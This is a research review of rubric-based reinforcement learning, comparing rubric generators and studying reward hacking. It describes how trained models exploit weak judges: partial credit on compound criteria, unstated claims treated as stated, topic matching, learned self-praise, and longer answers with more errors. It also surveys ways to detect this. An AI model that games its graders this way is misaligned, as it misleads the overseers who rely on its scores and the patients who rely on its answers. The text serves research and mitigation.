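Better rubrics should also make better rewards, and three teams tested this by training the same models with rubrics from different generators. Shen and colleagues used 4,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Qwen3-4B's reward rose by about 160% with their recursively decomposed rubrics, compared with 10% to 20% with other generated rubrics.

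These percentages aren't comparable, because each measures progress on a different rubric. A model that starts at 0.3 can gain 160%, while one that starts at 0.85 can gain at most 18%. Decomposition is designed to add criteria that few responses meet, so it leaves more room for improvement. The outside benchmarks are better evidence. Training against the decomposed rubrics gave the best overall results on BiGGen Bench, a general test with its own criteria for each prompt, and the best results on HealthBench-Hard, where Qwen3-4B gained 12.5 points for completeness but only 5.5 for accuracy.

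Tkachenko and colleagues compared Rubricon with recursive decomposition by training Qwen3.5-9B on 1,204 HealthBench prompts. On 500 other prompts, the model trained with Rubricon's rubrics scored 0.0315 higher under the physicians' criteria than the one trained with decomposition. The 95% confidence interval, 0.0207 to 0.0427, doesn't account for differences between repeated training runs. The percentages in the paper imply scores of about 0.61 before training, 0.70 with decomposition and 0.73 with Rubricon, so training with either method improved the score more than switching from decomposition to Rubricon did. The same judge supplied the training rewards and graded these responses, but Rubricon kept its advantage when GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 5 regraded them.

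Yang and colleagues tested RubricArmor by training three small Qwen models on 2,000 WildChat prompts and evaluating each with five measures. RubricArmor's rubrics gave the best result in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and measure. These combinations overlap a good deal because they come from three models and three benchmarks, and on BiGGen Bench the lead over the next-best method was less than a point. The table shows how often Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct won on AlpacaEval, with and without a correction for the judge's preference for long answers.

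| Rubrics used in training | Win rate | Win rate after length correction |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 27.7% | 28.9% |
| Written from the prompt alone | 32.9% | 30.2% |
| *Chasing the Tail* | 40.0% | 31.9% |
| RubricArmor | 39.6% | 33.6% |

Correcting for answer length reduces RubricArmor's gain from 12 points to 5 and *Chasing the Tail*'s from 12 to 3. Much of each gain evidently came from the model learning to write longer answers, though this accounts for less of RubricArmor's.

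None of the three teams trained a model on human-written rubrics, so their results show which generator works better but not how far any generator falls short of experts who write rubrics.

### A weak judge and a strong one

Reward hacking means raising a reward without getting better at what the reward is supposed to measure. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested whether the judge or the rubric is responsible. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with generated rubrics from RubricHub, on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science prompts. In each field, they trained once with GPT-4o-mini as a weak judge and once with GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one, keeping all other settings the same.

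A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then graded the responses with the same rubrics. Every 25 training steps, the researchers calculated an exploitation rate:

$$E = \frac{\sum_k w_k N_k J_k}{\sum_k w_k N_k}$$

The sums run over every criterion for every test prompt. $N_k$ is 1 if the training judge accepts criterion $k$ now but didn't at the previous check, $J_k$ is 1 if all three panel members reject it, and $w_k$ is its weight. The rate is therefore the share of apparent new progress that the panel unanimously rejects.

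| Training judge | Field | Agreement with the panel before training | Exploitation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 83% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 76% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

Before training, only about 10% of GPT-4o-mini's medical verdicts wrongly accepted a criterion. By the end, most of its new acceptances were wrong, because training had favored the kinds of responses it misjudges. Some of the initial 39% error rate among new acceptances may be due to chance, since a judge that gives inconsistent verdicts on a criterion will sometimes appear to have newly accepted it, but this doesn't explain the rise. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed about the same increase.

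In total, the weak judge wrongly accepted about seven times as many criteria as the strong one. GPT-5.4 described what went wrong in each of 53,447 cases, and another model sorted the descriptions into three groups:

- In 36.0%, the judge accepted part of a compound criterion. If a criterion asked for refrigeration within two hours in a shallow container, for example, it might pass a response that mentioned only the two hours.
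- In 34.6%, it treated something unstated as stated. It might pass "Explains why rice left out is dangerous" when the response only said not to leave rice out.
- In 29.4%, it matched the topic or a related idea instead of the exact requirement, such as accepting any remark about storage time as a number of days.

These proportions varied little during training, across fields, or between the two judges. The stronger judge made fewer mistakes, but they were of the same kinds. Breaking up compound criteria before training might therefore help with either judge, though Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test this.

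On HealthBench, where GPT-4.1 graded with physicians' criteria, the model trained with the weak judge improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 over the second half of training, still above its starting score. The model trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 and stayed near that level.

Real judges have many biases at once, so *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of one by adding a known bias to a judge without changing the rubric. In one run, the judge gave a bonus to responses containing self-praise. Training Qwen3-4B without the bonus raised its HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with it lowered the score to 36.1. In six of eight runs with various biases, the model learned to exploit the bonus, starting between steps 68 and 478. It tended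 to start sooner when the rewarded habit already accompanied good answers.

### What the rubric left out

A better judge can't penalize a flaw that the rubric doesn't mention. To look for such flaws, Mahmoud and colleagues had the same panel compare responses from the original model with responses from the model after medical training under the strong judge. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, but without it they preferred the original model on 78.4%. The panel also rated separate qualities of the responses from 1 to 7, on both the study's own medical prompts and HealthBench.

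| Quality | Medical prompts, before | After | HealthBench, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | 4.60 | 5.44 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | 4.78 | 4.36 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | 5.42 | 4.04 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | 5.82 | 5.56 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | 5.11 | 5.14 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | 4.64 | 4.41 |

This may be because about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded a response for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting. Less than 9% went to criteria that required the response to be correct or to avoid something. During training, the pass rate rose from 27.6% to 42.5% on the first group of criteria and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% on the second. The average response grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

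The lower rating for factual correctness was based on how many false claims a response contained, and the panel had instructions to favor a short, accurate answer over a long one with several errors. Responses that met more of the content criteria tended to contain more false claims, but the share of their claims that were false hardly changed. The trained model therefore seems to have made more errors mainly because it made more claims. The extra errors are still bad for a patient, who may act on any one of them. No doctors repeated the comparison without a rubric, so we don't know whether they would dislike the longer answers as much as the panel did.

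The four runs give a rough idea of how much of the loss came from the judge and how much from the rubric. In medicine, the overall rating fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and by 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31. If the strong judge had made no mistakes, the loss in its runs would be due to the rubric, and the weak judge would have caused a little over half of the loss in its own run in medicine and about four-fifths in science. The strong judge did make mistakes, so the rubric's share may be smaller. Each setting had only one training run.

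There is little evidence that adding negative criteria is an effective remedy. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, removing all the pitfall criteria from the generated rubrics left the HealthBench score unchanged at 37.2%. The paper suggests that models are bad at predicting which failures to penalize. HealthBench may also be a poor test of negative criteria, because about three-quarters of its own scoring weight rewards content.

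### Which measurements reveal the damage

The training reward is nearly useless for detecting these problems. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B with RubricHub's medical rubrics and GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and the reward reached about 98%. On HealthBench-Hard, GPT-4o-mini's scores for the model kept rising, to 72%, but Claude Sonnet 4.6's score for the same responses peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined. In a similar run on science, Claude's score fell from 67.5% to about 46%.

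Their remedy is dropout, which ignores a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step so that no single criterion is a constant target. In the last third of training, this raised Claude's average score by up to 2.0 points in medicine and 7.0 in science. The training reward stayed within two points of its previous level in both fields, so it barely indicated which model was better. But dropout only reduced the decline, and it can't add a penalty the rubric lacks.

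Regrading with a stronger judge from another company can therefore reveal that a model has learned to exploit the training judge. Mahmoud and colleagues also found a cheaper warning sign. They have the model write responses with the rubric in its prompt, then measure how much less probability the model assigns to those responses when the rubric is removed. When this gap stops shrinking, training has probably stopped helping. In all four runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's scores peaked. But both methods rely on the rubric, so neither can reveal what the rubric omits.

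A benchmark with human-written criteria is a more independent test, but it can miss the same problems the rubric misses. In Mahmoud and colleagues' strong-judge run, the HealthBench score rose from 0.21 to about 0.31 while the panel's overall rating, given without a rubric, fell slightly. The HealthBench gains for Rubricon and recursive decomposition are real improvements on the criteria physicians wrote, but they don't rule out a similar decline in conciseness or accuracy.

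The damage also may not show up on general chat benchmarks. In one of Wang and colleagues' runs, learning to praise itself lowered a model's score on an instruction-following test from 31.7 to 23.7, but its score on Arena-Hard, where a judge model compares responses, went from 10.3 to 10.5. They suggest that the habits the model learned happened to suit Arena-Hard's judge.

Grading with answer keys or programs doesn't depend on a judge's tastes, but it works only for some tasks. For open-ended answers, developers can rate individual qualities without a rubric, adjust comparisons for length, and count false claims. An overall score alone could hide a loss of accuracy if completeness improved.

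### Training a model on its own criteria

If a model's rubrics omit the requirements that it fails to meet, training on those rubrics won't correct the failures. It could also make them worse if they help the score. If every response in a group has the same flaw, training can't favor responses without it, so the flaw should persist. If only some responses have the flaw and those responses also meet more of the listed criteria, the flaw will spread.

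The nearest experiment is in *Rubrics as Rewards*, which trained Qwen2.5-7B with rubrics that several models had written without reference answers. The trained model scored 31.9% on HealthBench when the rubrics came from Qwen-7B-Instruct, a close relative. It scored 31.1% and 32.7% with rubrics from larger Qwen models, 32.4% with o3-mini's and 34.2% with GPT-4o's. Using criteria from a close relative therefore had no obvious disadvantage. But for this experiment, the paper reports only an overall score, which could stay the same even if the model got worse at whatever its relative's rubrics left out.

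Mahmoud and colleagues measured qualities that the rubrics neglected, but several models wrote RubricHub's criteria, so the losses can't be traced to one model's weaknesses. Shan and Shao's *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) warns that updating a model and its rubrics together risks feedback loops and drifting criteria. The survey cites no experiment that measures how a model changes on the requirements its own rubrics omit, and none of the training studies here measures this.

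Such an experiment could start from the human-checked list of omissions described earlier. Researchers would train one copy of model A on A's own rubrics and another on rubrics by model B, with the same prompts and judge. People would then grade both copies' outputs on the requirements that only A's rubrics omit. If the first copy did worse on these than it had before training and the second did not, A's omissions would be the likely cause. Training a third copy on A's rubrics with the missing criteria added would show whether the additions prevent the decline.
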